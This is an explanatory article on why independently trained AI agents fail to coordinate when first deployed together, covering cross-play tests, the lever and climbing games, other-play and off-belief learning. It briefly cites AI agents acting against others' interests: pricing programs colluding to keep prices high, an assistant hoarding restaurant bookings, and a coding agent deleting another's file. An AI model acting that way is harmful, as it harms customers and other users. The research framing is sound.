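# Failures when independently trained agents are first deployed in a shared environment

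## What it means for separately trained agents to meet

In October 2026 three driverless taxis, one each from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, and none could get past the others, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report on a bystander's video.

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Training usually produces this rule, rather than engineers writing it by hand. The training is often by trial and error: the program acts many thousands of times, and the training process adjusts the policy towards actions that scored higher. Deployment is the agent's release into actual use. A language-model agent is a large language model given tools and a task and left to act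 over many steps. It is an agent in the same sense, although its developer may never have trained it for that task.

Agents that do well alone, or with the partners they trained with, can fail when they first meet agents that somebody else built or instructed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon interact. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues point in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) to coding software such as Cursor, where models from different providers already work on the same code.

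Researchers test for the problem by comparing self-play with cross-play. In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, researchers test agents that trained separately and have never practiced together. Scores in the two can differ enormously, and researchers usually suspect that the cause is a convention, a choice that works only because the partner makes the matching choice. Driving on the left, for example, is safe only where everyone else does it too.

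### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduced the difficulty to a one-move game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who cannot communicate face the same ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its payoff; otherwise they receive nothing. Nine of the levers have a payoff of 1.0, and one has a payoff of 0.9. The nine have no labels or particular order, so nothing distinguishes one from another.

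When two players train on this game by self-play, the team's expected score is the sum of r(i) × p(i) × q(i) over all ten levers, where r(i) is what lever i pays and p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that the first and second player pull it. The highest possible score is 1.0, which the pair reaches by settling on any one of the nine better levers. Which one they settle on depends on chance. Early on, both players pull more or less at random, and they may happen to match on, say, the fourth lever slightly more often than on the rest. Training then makes both more likely to pull the fourth lever, which produces more matches there, until neither pulls anything else. A procedure that finds the best team score never ends on the 0.9 lever, because a pair that always pulled it would score 0.1 below the maximum.

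When a player from one such pair meets a player from another, each has already settled on one of nine equally likely levers. They match with probability 1/9, so their expected score is 1.0 × 1/9, or about 0.11. If they had prepared to meet a stranger, both could have noticed that exactly one lever is unlike all the others and pulled it, earning 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance events in training). Self-play agents scored 1.0 with their own partners but failed with agents from other self-play runs, while agents trained by other-play, a method designed for meeting strangers, scored 0.9 in both cases.

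The 0.9 lever can be the better choice even when the stranger is unlikely to pull it. If the stranger pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the nine 1.0 levers, pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9p on average and pulling a 1.0 lever earns (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever therefore earns more once p exceeds 1/9.1, about 11%. But a partner trained only by ordinary self-play has a p of zero, so pulling the 0.9 lever with that partner earns nothing.

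Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose separately trained agents cooperate the first time they meet. The designers can agree on the method beforehand, so each may assume that the other's agent was also trained to work with strangers. Ad hoc teamwork is a different problem, that of building one agent that can join unfamiliar teammates and be useful to them, whoever trained them. Hu and colleagues explain that work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its teammates as it goes, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to revise the policy.

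The missing labels matter because a label can make one choice obvious. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, and game theorists call such an obvious meeting place a focal point. Language models have learned many of them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models with people. The models often coordinated without communication as well as people did, or better, but they failed consistently where the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or cultural nuance. Two language models would therefore coordinate more easily on ten numbered levers than on ten blank ones. The blank version suits agents that learned from scratch, and it is the version that theorists have formalised. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and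 colleagues (2021) defined a problem in which the players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for their actions and observations. They also concluded that this label-free problem does not quite capture the goal of zero-shot coordination.

### The cross-play matrix

With more than two agents, testers set out the results as a grid. Each row is an agent in the first player's seat, each column is an agent in the second player's seat, and each cell holds the average score of that pairing. The diagonal, where an agent meets its own training partner, gives the self-play scores. Every other cell is cross-play. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 10:

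| | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| B first | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| C first | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formulas. For S agents, with M(i, j) the score when agent i sits first and agent j second:

average self-play = (1/S) × the sum of M(i, i) over all i

average cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j

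self-play to cross-play gap = average self-play − average cross-play

In the example the diagonal averages (10 + 9 + 8)/3 = 9 and the other six cells average 24/6 = 4, so the gap is 5. The gap doesn't show how much the pairs differ. A and C do passably together, scoring 7 in either seating, but neither can work with B. Scores can also depend on seating. A and B score 2 in one seating and 4 in the other, which is why a pair's cross-play score is the mean of both.

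A small gap does not show that the agents are good, since three very weak agents would score near zero in every pairing and show no gap. Wolski and colleagues guard against this by discarding agents that perform poorly in self-play. They also warn that cells in the same row are not independent measurements, because they share an agent. Three weak agents, each tested against every other agent, can lower scores across much of the grid and make an average look worse or more certain than it is.

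The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be wider for real agents than in the invented example. Hu and colleagues used self-play to train 12 agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The agents differed in random seed and network architecture. They averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

### Kinds of failure

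Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether the agents are supposed to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share an objective. Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation where there should be competition, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. This report excludes collusion, because colluding agents have managed to cooperate. It also covers only first meetings between independently trained agents, whereas the taxonomy includes groups with a long shared history.

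Agents share an objective only if they succeed or fail together. If two agents each try to win the same prize for themselves, their objectives differ, and when they compete for it, that is conflict. If they win or lose the prize as a team, a failure to win it is miscoordination. Few pairs of people share an objective exactly, but software agents can, because one owner can give several of them the identical goal.

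The category of conflict covers two situations that call for different remedies. In a resource conflict, agents fail because they draw on the same limited budget, road, server or calendar. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The users' goals are compatible, but a few such assistants would leave no tables to book. In a conflict of goals, the agents want incompatible things from each other. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may each hold out for a different price and fail to agree on a sale.

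Interference occurs when one agent's actions undo, block or damage another's work, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a coding agent interferes with another when it deletes a file the other needs. If both agents were working towards the same finished program, this is also miscoordination.

### How separate is separate?

Experiments on "strangers" vary widely in how much the agents differ from each other. Five sources of difference recur, listed here from weakest to strongest.

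1. Instructions. The agents are copies of one model with different prompts, roles or tasks. A large part of the evidence on language-model agents comes from such copies.
2. Random seed. The method and code are the same and only the chance events of training differ, as in the lever game. Language models do not retrain for each task, so Hayler and colleagues treat each fresh answer from a model as the counterpart of a training run. When they had one model write two programs for the same game on separate occasions, the two often used incompatible strategies.
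3. Code. Different programmers implement the same method in different ways. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying the technical details of other-play and kept 11 competent versions, with eight seeds each. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions 4.85. The change of code cost nothing measurable, at least for this one method in this one game.
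4. Training method, including the training data. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules that have them pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for untouched copies. The researchers chose the rules to clash, so the result shows what a clash costs and gives no idea how often one would arise by itself.
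5. Developer. Separate firms usually differ in all of the above at once, and in much that outsiders never see.

For the last of these, Hayler and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the lever game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can either switch a light on or leave it off as a free signal, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal too. A correct guess by the partner earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes, so strangers do best to remove the wall and take a sure 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled a cat with the light on. In one game OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as the guesser, judged it natural that the light meant a dog. Pairs of models from different developers scored well below 5 on average. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) reports a similar result from a game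 in which one model writes a text to guide another to a target word. Pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of the same model.

The list is ordered by how much separates the agents, and the damage may not follow the same order. Hayler and colleagues added a note to the prompt telling each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a settled idea of the natural code could have used that to earn the full 10. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without the note, but only about 5% of the time with it. Otherwise, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information.

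### Choosing alike and choosing differently

The lever game rewards agents for making the same choice, but when two cars meet on a road too narrow for both, one has to go while the other waits. Copies of the same agent have an advantage in the lever game and a handicap on the road, because two cars with the same deterministic policy and the same view will both advance or both hold back. If each car instead goes with independent probability p, exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half on a single try. To do better, they need something that tells them apart, such as which arrived first.

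*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model on one-move games without communication, and told each copy that its counterpart was the same model. It used the score at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone, as the baseline. In two-player games, the models did well on most kinds of task, especially those that required matching choices. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, scored below this baseline when the players had to choose differently and when both wanted to match but preferred different options.

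So a test with copies overstates how well agents will do with separately trained partners on tasks like the levers. It may understate this on tasks like the narrow road, since a car that tends to push ahead and a rival firm's car that tends to yield could pass each other without trouble.

Researchers explain failures at first meeting in five main ways. First, agents that learn at the same time keep changing one another's surroundings, so a policy may fit partners whose behaviour has since changed. Second, agents trained together develop arbitrary conventions that an outsider could not guess, such as which of several equally rewarded levers to pull. Third, the agents have trained with too few kinds of partner to cope with a new one. Fourth, agents whose interests only partly agree may clash because they pursue different goals or have different ideas of a fair division. Fifth, the shared environment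 may have no rules for dividing its road space, computing time or money among the agents that use it.

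## First view: each agent's world changes as the others learn

Most methods of training by trial and error assume that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. If an action worked nine times out of ten yesterday, it should work as often today, or the agent's experience is a poor guide. This assumption fails when other agents in the same environment are also learning, because their policies change. Researchers call this kind of change in an agent's environment over time non-stationarity.

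Tan (1993) gave an early demonstration in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated hunters that chased prey on a grid. Each hunter was an independent learner: it learned only from its own observations and rewards and treated everyone else as part of the environment. In one task there were two prey, and catching either one took both hunters. Each hunter learned to head straight for a prey, so they succeeded only when both happened to chase the same one. Their performance kept fluctuating as training went on. Tan wrote that "they ignore each other", because a hunter couldn't tell whether its partner was nearby or far away. Hunters that could see each other learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to tell apart, but they eventually caught prey much faster.

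### What one agent sees

Write s for the current situation, a_i for agent i's action and a_−i for the actions of all the other agents. The environment has a fixed rule, P_env(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i), which gives the probability that the next situation is s′. An independent learner never observes a_−i. What it experiences is an average over the other agents' choices, which *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) writes as

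P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = the sum over all a_−i of P_env(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) × π_−i(a_−i | s)

Here π_−i(a_−i | s) is the probability that the other agents, following their policies, choose a_−i in situation s. P_env never changes, but π_−i changes whenever another agent learns something, which can change P_i.

Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting at a doorway wide enough for one. A robot that advances gets through if the other waits, but they jam if both advance. If the first robot always advances and the second waits 90% of the time, the first gets through with probability 0.9. If the second robot then learns to wait only 20% of the time, that probability falls to 0.2, although neither the doorway nor the first robot's policy has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected score can change while its own policy and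 the environment stay fixed.

A learning partner also breaks the Markov property, which most guarantees for single-agent learning depend on. The property holds when the current situation contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat explain in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (2012) that a learning partner's choices depend on the history of play. Whether the second robot waits may depend on how often it has jammed before, and nothing visible at the doorway shows that history.

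### Partners that keep learning and partners that are only different

A partner that keeps learning after deployment is easy to confuse with a frozen partner whose policy differs from those of the agents' training partners. If the partner keeps learning, π_−i keeps changing. With a frozen partner, the formula changes only once, when the agents first meet.

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that if the other agents are not learning, the environment is Markovian and ordinary single-agent learning is enough. So an agent should eventually learn to deal with an unfamiliar agent that has stopped learning, if it can practise with it. But this doesn't help when the two first meet, or if the agent itself has also stopped learning.

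Non-stationarity explains only some of the failures between independently trained agents. The Hanabi agents that averaged 2.52 out of 25 in cross-play had finished training, so their policies were no longer changing, but each agent differed from the partner the other had trained with.

When both sides keep learning, they can keep reacting to each other's changes indefinitely. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then moves to rock, and the cycle can continue. This can happen even when agents share a goal. If the two robots jam at the door and each separately learns to wait, both stand there. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026), a position paper on teams of remote robots, likewise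 warns that each robot may find a promising update to its own policy without the team improving.

### The climbing game

Learners with identical rewards can still miss the best outcome, even in a tiny game. The standard example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table cell for that pair of choices.

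| | Second plays a | Second plays b | Second plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both would do best by playing a. Early in training, though, each partner chooses more or less at random, so the first agent's actions earn on average:

a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33

b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67

c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

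The second agent's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Action c has the highest average for both agents, so both gradually shift to c and score 5.

While the second agent keeps playing c, the first discovers that b earns 6 and switches to it. The second then discovers that b now earns 7 and switches too. Once both play b, they are stuck, because an agent that tries a on its own gets −30 and an agent that tries c on its own gets 6 or 0. Claus and Boutilier's learners took this route and stopped at 7. Claus and Boutilier also proved that, under certain conditions on how the agents learn and explore, such learners almost surely reach a Nash equilibrium in games like this, but it need not be the best one.

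Each agent's low estimate of a was correct given how its partner was playing at the time. If the second agent plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c, the first earns 11p − 15(1 − p) from a and 2.5(1 − p) from c. Action a is the better choice only when p exceeds 17.5/28.5, or about 61%. The threshold for the second agent is about 65%, and neither agent will play a that often until the other already does.

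Tan's hunters did better once they could see where their partner was. In the climbing game, Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe their partner's actions and learn a separate value for every pair of actions. These agents can learn that a payoff of 11 is available, but they did little better than independent learners because they chose the action with the highest average payoff given the partner's past behaviour.

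### Other ways for learners to miss each other

Matignon and colleagues call the difficulty in the climbing game a shadowed equilibrium, because the penalties for a mismatch hide the best outcome behind a safer one. They list it alongside non-stationarity and three other problems:

- Equally good solutions may not mix. In a companion to the climbing game, both agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, but a mismatch between a and c can cost them 100. The lever game has the same structure without the penalty, and the arbitrary conventions that result are the subject of the second view.
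- Rewards may be random. When an agent's reward drops, it can't tell whether its partner has changed or it was unlucky.
- Partners explore. Learning agents occasionally try an action at random, and if each of n agents does so with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, that is 65%. An agent that mistakes a partner's experiment for a new policy may adjust to it and lose a good habit, which then unsettles the partner.

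These problems get worse when they occur together. In a version of the penalty game with random rewards, plain independent learners found a best outcome in 98% of trials with three agents but in 6% with four. Success also depended on careful tuning. In the two-agent game, changing only how quickly the agents reduced their exploration moved the success rate from 0% to 96.6%. The researchers tuned both agents together by trial and error, which developers working separately could not do.

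### Remedies, and who can use them

Some remedies make agents give less weight to low rewards. An optimistic learner ignores penalties and remembers the best reward each action has ever produced, assuming that a competent partner will eventually choose the matching action. In the climbing game, the first agent remembers 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, so it plays a. Lenient learners start out this way but ignore fewer low rewards as they gain experience. Hysteretic learners use two learning rates, a fast one when the result is better than expected and a slow one when it is worse. Recursive FMQ estimates an action's value between its best and average rewards, according to how often the best one recurs.

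The "win or learn fast" method also varies the learning rate, but it was designed for competitive games. An agent using it changes its policy slowly while it does better than its own past average and quickly while it does worse.

Matignon and colleagues ran each method for 500 trials on the climbing game and counted how often the agents ended up at the best outcome. The agents in a trial used the same method and learned together from the start.

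| Method | Fixed rewards | Some rewards random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain independent learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Win or learn fast | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Optimism works perfectly when rewards involve no chance, but when they do, an optimistic agent mistakes a lucky reward for a typical one. Optimism is still useful with modern neural networks. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), optimistic agents averaged 11 a round over 25 rounds of the climbing game (275 in total), while the other methods averaged 6 to 7 (150 to 175 in total).

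But optimism depends on the partner learning too. Suppose an optimistic agent that learned to play a meets a frozen agent that learned to play b. The optimistic agent ignores penalties, so it keeps playing a, and the pair loses 30 every round.

Centralised training is another way to remove the moving target. During training, a program called a critic receives every agent's observations and actions and uses them to estimate how well each agent is doing. Because the critic has the other agents' actions, it does not have to average over them, and Papoudakis and colleagues explain that this makes learning more stable. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic.

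Separate developers can't easily do this. They would have to train at the same time and give one another's critics access to the observations and actions of unreleased agents, and their agents would still not have trained with those of a firm outside the arrangement. A centralised critic also doesn't guarantee the best outcome. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that in the climbing game such a critic had the information about the payoff of 11, but the agents learning from it could not use that information effectively. On average, the critic pushed their policies in the same direction as separate critics would have.

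### When a partner gets a software update

Many deployed agents change only occasionally, when a developer ships a new version. The agents that work with them therefore see long periods of stable behavior interrupted by sudden changes.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, measured one of these jumps. They trained three models of different sizes from Qwen2.5, a generation of Alibaba's language models, to solve problems by taking turns adding to a shared text. After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with the newer Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion. The team's score on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, immediately fell by 18% and recovered gradually with further training. The drop largely disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the new model on 500 samples of the team's work, keeping its behaviour close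 to that of the model it replaced. Both the further training and the adjustment required access to the team, which the developer of a single agent would usually lack.

The same researchers worked out how error can grow when developers update agents using out-of-date recordings of their partners. Suppose n agents are updated one after another, all using recordings made before the first update. The second agent's recordings miss one update, the third's miss two, and the last agent's miss n − 1. The total is n(n − 1)/2 missed updates, so the possible error grows roughly with the square of the team's size. If developers make new recordings after each update, it grows only in proportion to n. With eight copies of a small Qwen3 model, each trained separately within the team, the out-of-date method scored 58.7% on a set of mathematics problems. Making new recordings and limiting how much each update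 could change a model raised the score to 87.9%.

An update that improves one partner can make the team worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) shows this with people as the other partner. Participants worked with an AI classifier for 150 rounds and learned where it tended to go wrong. Halfway through, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams improved when the update was compatible with what people had learned. But when the new version made its mistakes in different places, teams did worse than they would have with the old version, because people had to relearn when to trust it.

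Updating a language model often fixes some mistakes and introduces others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. It found a 22.6% regression rate between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0, where a regression is a judgement that the older version got right and the newer one gets wrong. Regressions are also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six version changes on six benchmarks and found that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, predicted them across tasks. Both studies make it plausible that an update would disrupt another agent that had come to rely on the old behaviour, but they tested models on their own and did not measure this.

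### Independent learners often succeed together

The main objection to this view is that independent learners often do fine. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says they may never settle in theory but reports satisfactory results in practice. Matignon and colleagues had 270 simulated actuators push an object across a surface, each one a separate learner that could not observe the others' actions. After 300 attempts, plain independent learners needed about 20 steps, compared with a best possible of about three. This was far from optimal, but the agents had learned to coordinate.

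These successes are evidence about agents that learned together, and some of those agents were hardly separate. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) trained all its "independent" agents through a single shared network, so each agent's partners ran the same policy.

Even properly separate learners can coordinate with each other but fail with agents they didn't train with. In Claus and Boutilier's simplest game, two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive a reward of 10 if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. Independent learners soon coordinated, and over 100 trials they settled on each of the two solutions about half the time. As in the lever game, frozen agents taken from different trials would often fail to match. Non-stationarity can't explain those failures, because neither agent is still changing.

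## Second view: agents trained together pick up arbitrary conventions

Independently trained agents can fail to work together even after they have stopped learning. According to the second view, this happens because self-play rewards any convention that training partners share, however arbitrary, so separate training runs end with different conventions. Researchers who study zero-shot coordination look for training methods that prevent this.

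An early measurement predates the term. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds, repeated the training with nothing changed but the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. They called the resulting problem joint policy correlation and measured it as a proportional loss:

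loss = (D − O)/D

Here D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of mixed pairs. In laser tag, where an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, swapping partners lowered the two players' combined score on the smallest map from 30.44 to 20.03 (34.2%). On the largest map, where agents could see less of their surroundings, the score fell from 20.15 to 5.71 (71.7%). Swapping partners lowered scores by only 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and 2.2% in one of walking to separate destinations, probably because neither needs much coordination.

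Laser tag is an imperfect test of cooperation, since each agent scores by tagging the other. The measurement also doesn't show that conventions caused the loss. Lanctot and colleagues described the agents as overfitted to their training partners. They cut the loss on the largest map to 15.0% by training each agent with a mixture of partners, the remedy the third view recommends.

### Other-play

The best-known rule for avoiding private codes is other-play, which starts from the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. If a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, swapping left and right everywhere gives the same problem. In the lever game, swapping any of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0 with each other leaves the game unchanged, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever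 does not.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the first player follows π₁ and the second follows π₂. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest

average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after the relabelling φ. Suppose both players always pull the fourth lever. Self-play gives this a score of 1.0. Under other-play, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine better levers with equal probability, so the score is 1/9. If both players always pull the 0.9 lever, no relabelling can move the choice, and the score is 0.9.

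Developers can draw a random relabelling for each agent before each training game instead of computing this average. The agent then observes and acts through its relabelling. In Hanabi, whose colours are interchangeable, one agent's red may be its partner's blue. A code such as "a red hint means play your first card" then stops working, because the partner sees a hint of another colour.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team must play each colour in order from 1 to 5. Each correct card earns a point, and each wrong one loses the team one of its three lives. Under the usual scoring, a team that loses all three gets zero. Hints are scarce, so players benefit from making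 them convey more than their literal meaning, and agents trained together can develop private codes to do this.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network architectures and three seeds for each.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
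| Other-play with a card-prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the card-prediction task, the agent also learns to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard. The task doesn't use symmetries, but on its own it raised cross-play scores slightly more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal.

In one failed pairing, a self-play agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed codes that depend on a particular colour but left those that treat all colours alike. One agent trained by other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not disrupt that convention.

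In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Players who ran out of lives kept the points they had. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so that score was a poor predictor of how well it would do with people.

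### Off-belief learning

Other-play restricts which codes agents can use, but they still learn to read hidden meanings into their partners' actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Off-Belief Learning*. Their agent chooses each action as if a fixed policy, π₀ (usually random play), had produced all past actions, and as if everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from then on. If a partner points out a green card, the agent infers only that the card is green, because a random player could have given that hint for no reason. But it expects sensible play in future, so it still learns to give hints that a sensible partner can use.

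The cat-and-dog game described earlier shows the effect. In this version the signaller can also give up and take 1 point, and the guesser can give up and take 0.5. If the guesser treats the light as random, guessing earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so giving up is better. Using the light therefore earns the team 0.5, while the signaller can earn it 1 by giving up at the start or 10 − 5 = 5 by removing the wall. In ten training runs with different seeds, off-belief agents learned to remove the wall and scored 5 with every partner. Self-play agents learned to use the light, and scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest.

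Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one possible result for a given π₀. The policy picks each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is a fixed number called the temperature and Q(a) is the expected score from a if π₀ produced the past and π₁ will produce the future. At the last move there is no future, and π₀ determines what the agent believes about the past, so Q and the policy are both fixed. That fixes the policy at the move before, and so on back to the first move. Self-play has no such starting point, because the meaning of a hint depends on when partners give it, which in turn depends on its meaning.

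Developers can repeat the process with the finished policy as the new π₀. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. Because level 1 agents give helpful hints, the level 2 agent may infer a little more from those actions. This brings conventions back, but every developer should get the same ones.

The table compares the methods in two-player Hanabi, with five seeds each. The last two columns show scores when paired with an agent that mainly uses colour hints and with one that learned to imitate human games.

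| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the colour-hint agent | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents do badly with the colour-hint agent because they consistently settle on number hints. In an example from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner draws the red 3. An other-play agent hints "3", and the partner plays the card, assuming it is red. A partner used to colour hints would not understand the hint.

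Cui and colleagues used an older idea from game theory, in which each level of agent learns to play well with the level below and the lowest level plays at random. Other researchers had trained the levels one after another, and their agents did very badly in Hanabi. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once, so that no agent could overfit to a frozen partner, and reported results competitive with off-belief learning. Their method does not require knowledge of the game's symmetries or a simulator.

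Off-belief learning works only when players take turns. If both act at once, there is no past action to interpret, and the method is the same as self-play. Developers can get around this by having one player choose first in secret, but in the lever game this helps little. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so each 1.0 lever looks worth 0.1 and the 0.9 lever looks worth 0.09. It therefore picks at random from the nine better levers, the first player can do no better than the same, and they score about 0.11 on average.

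### When a rule has two right answers

Other-play, which was meant to bring every developer to the same policy, can fail because some games have several policies that are equally good under other-play but don't work together. Treutlein and colleagues showed this in a game with two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees what the other pulled before the second round.

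In the first round the players can only choose at random, and they match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. Either plan has an expected score of 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. But if one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected score is −0.5.

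Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-break to other-play. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with an agreed function (a neural network with fixed random weights), and keeps the one with the highest score. This brought cross-play close to the best possible, and they proved that other-play with a suitable tie-break is optimal when developers share an algorithm but no labels.

They were still unhappy with it, because an agreed random network is the kind of arbitrary arrangement that strangers don't have. A preference for simple policies would be a more natural tie-break, and would favour repeating over switching. In another of their games, though, every policy that is optimal under other-play arbitrarily picks one of the two players to change lever after a mismatch. They proposed letting developers agree on high-level ideas but not on seeds, parameters or code, and acknowledged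 that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

### Learning the symmetries, or avoiding the need for them

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be impractical to find in a large environment. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) had agents learn the symmetries from play. They also used a broader definition, in which an expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into others that score just as well, even if it changes the rules of the game. Swapping two matching choices therefore counts as a symmetry if both give the same total reward, even if they do so in different ways.

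In the Hanabi experiment, each developer trained six policies, tried 64 random swaps of two actions, and learned how to relabel the observations to go with each swap. The developer then used the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score for other-play. Agents trained this way averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used other-play with all 120 relabellings of the colours and 4.02 for plain self-play agents. Each group had five agents that differed in random seed. Other-play scored far higher than 8.61 in the earlier experiments, which used a different learning algorithm, so its benefit depends heavily on the algorithm used with it. The wider symmetries don't resolve the choice between repeating and switching in the two-lever game either.

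Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a common training setting can do much of this work. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Many training methods add a small bonus for it so that agents keep exploring, and a number called the entropy coefficient sets the size of the bonus. The researchers use this game as an example:

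| | Second plays a | Second plays b | Second plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays a | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| First plays b | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| First plays c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

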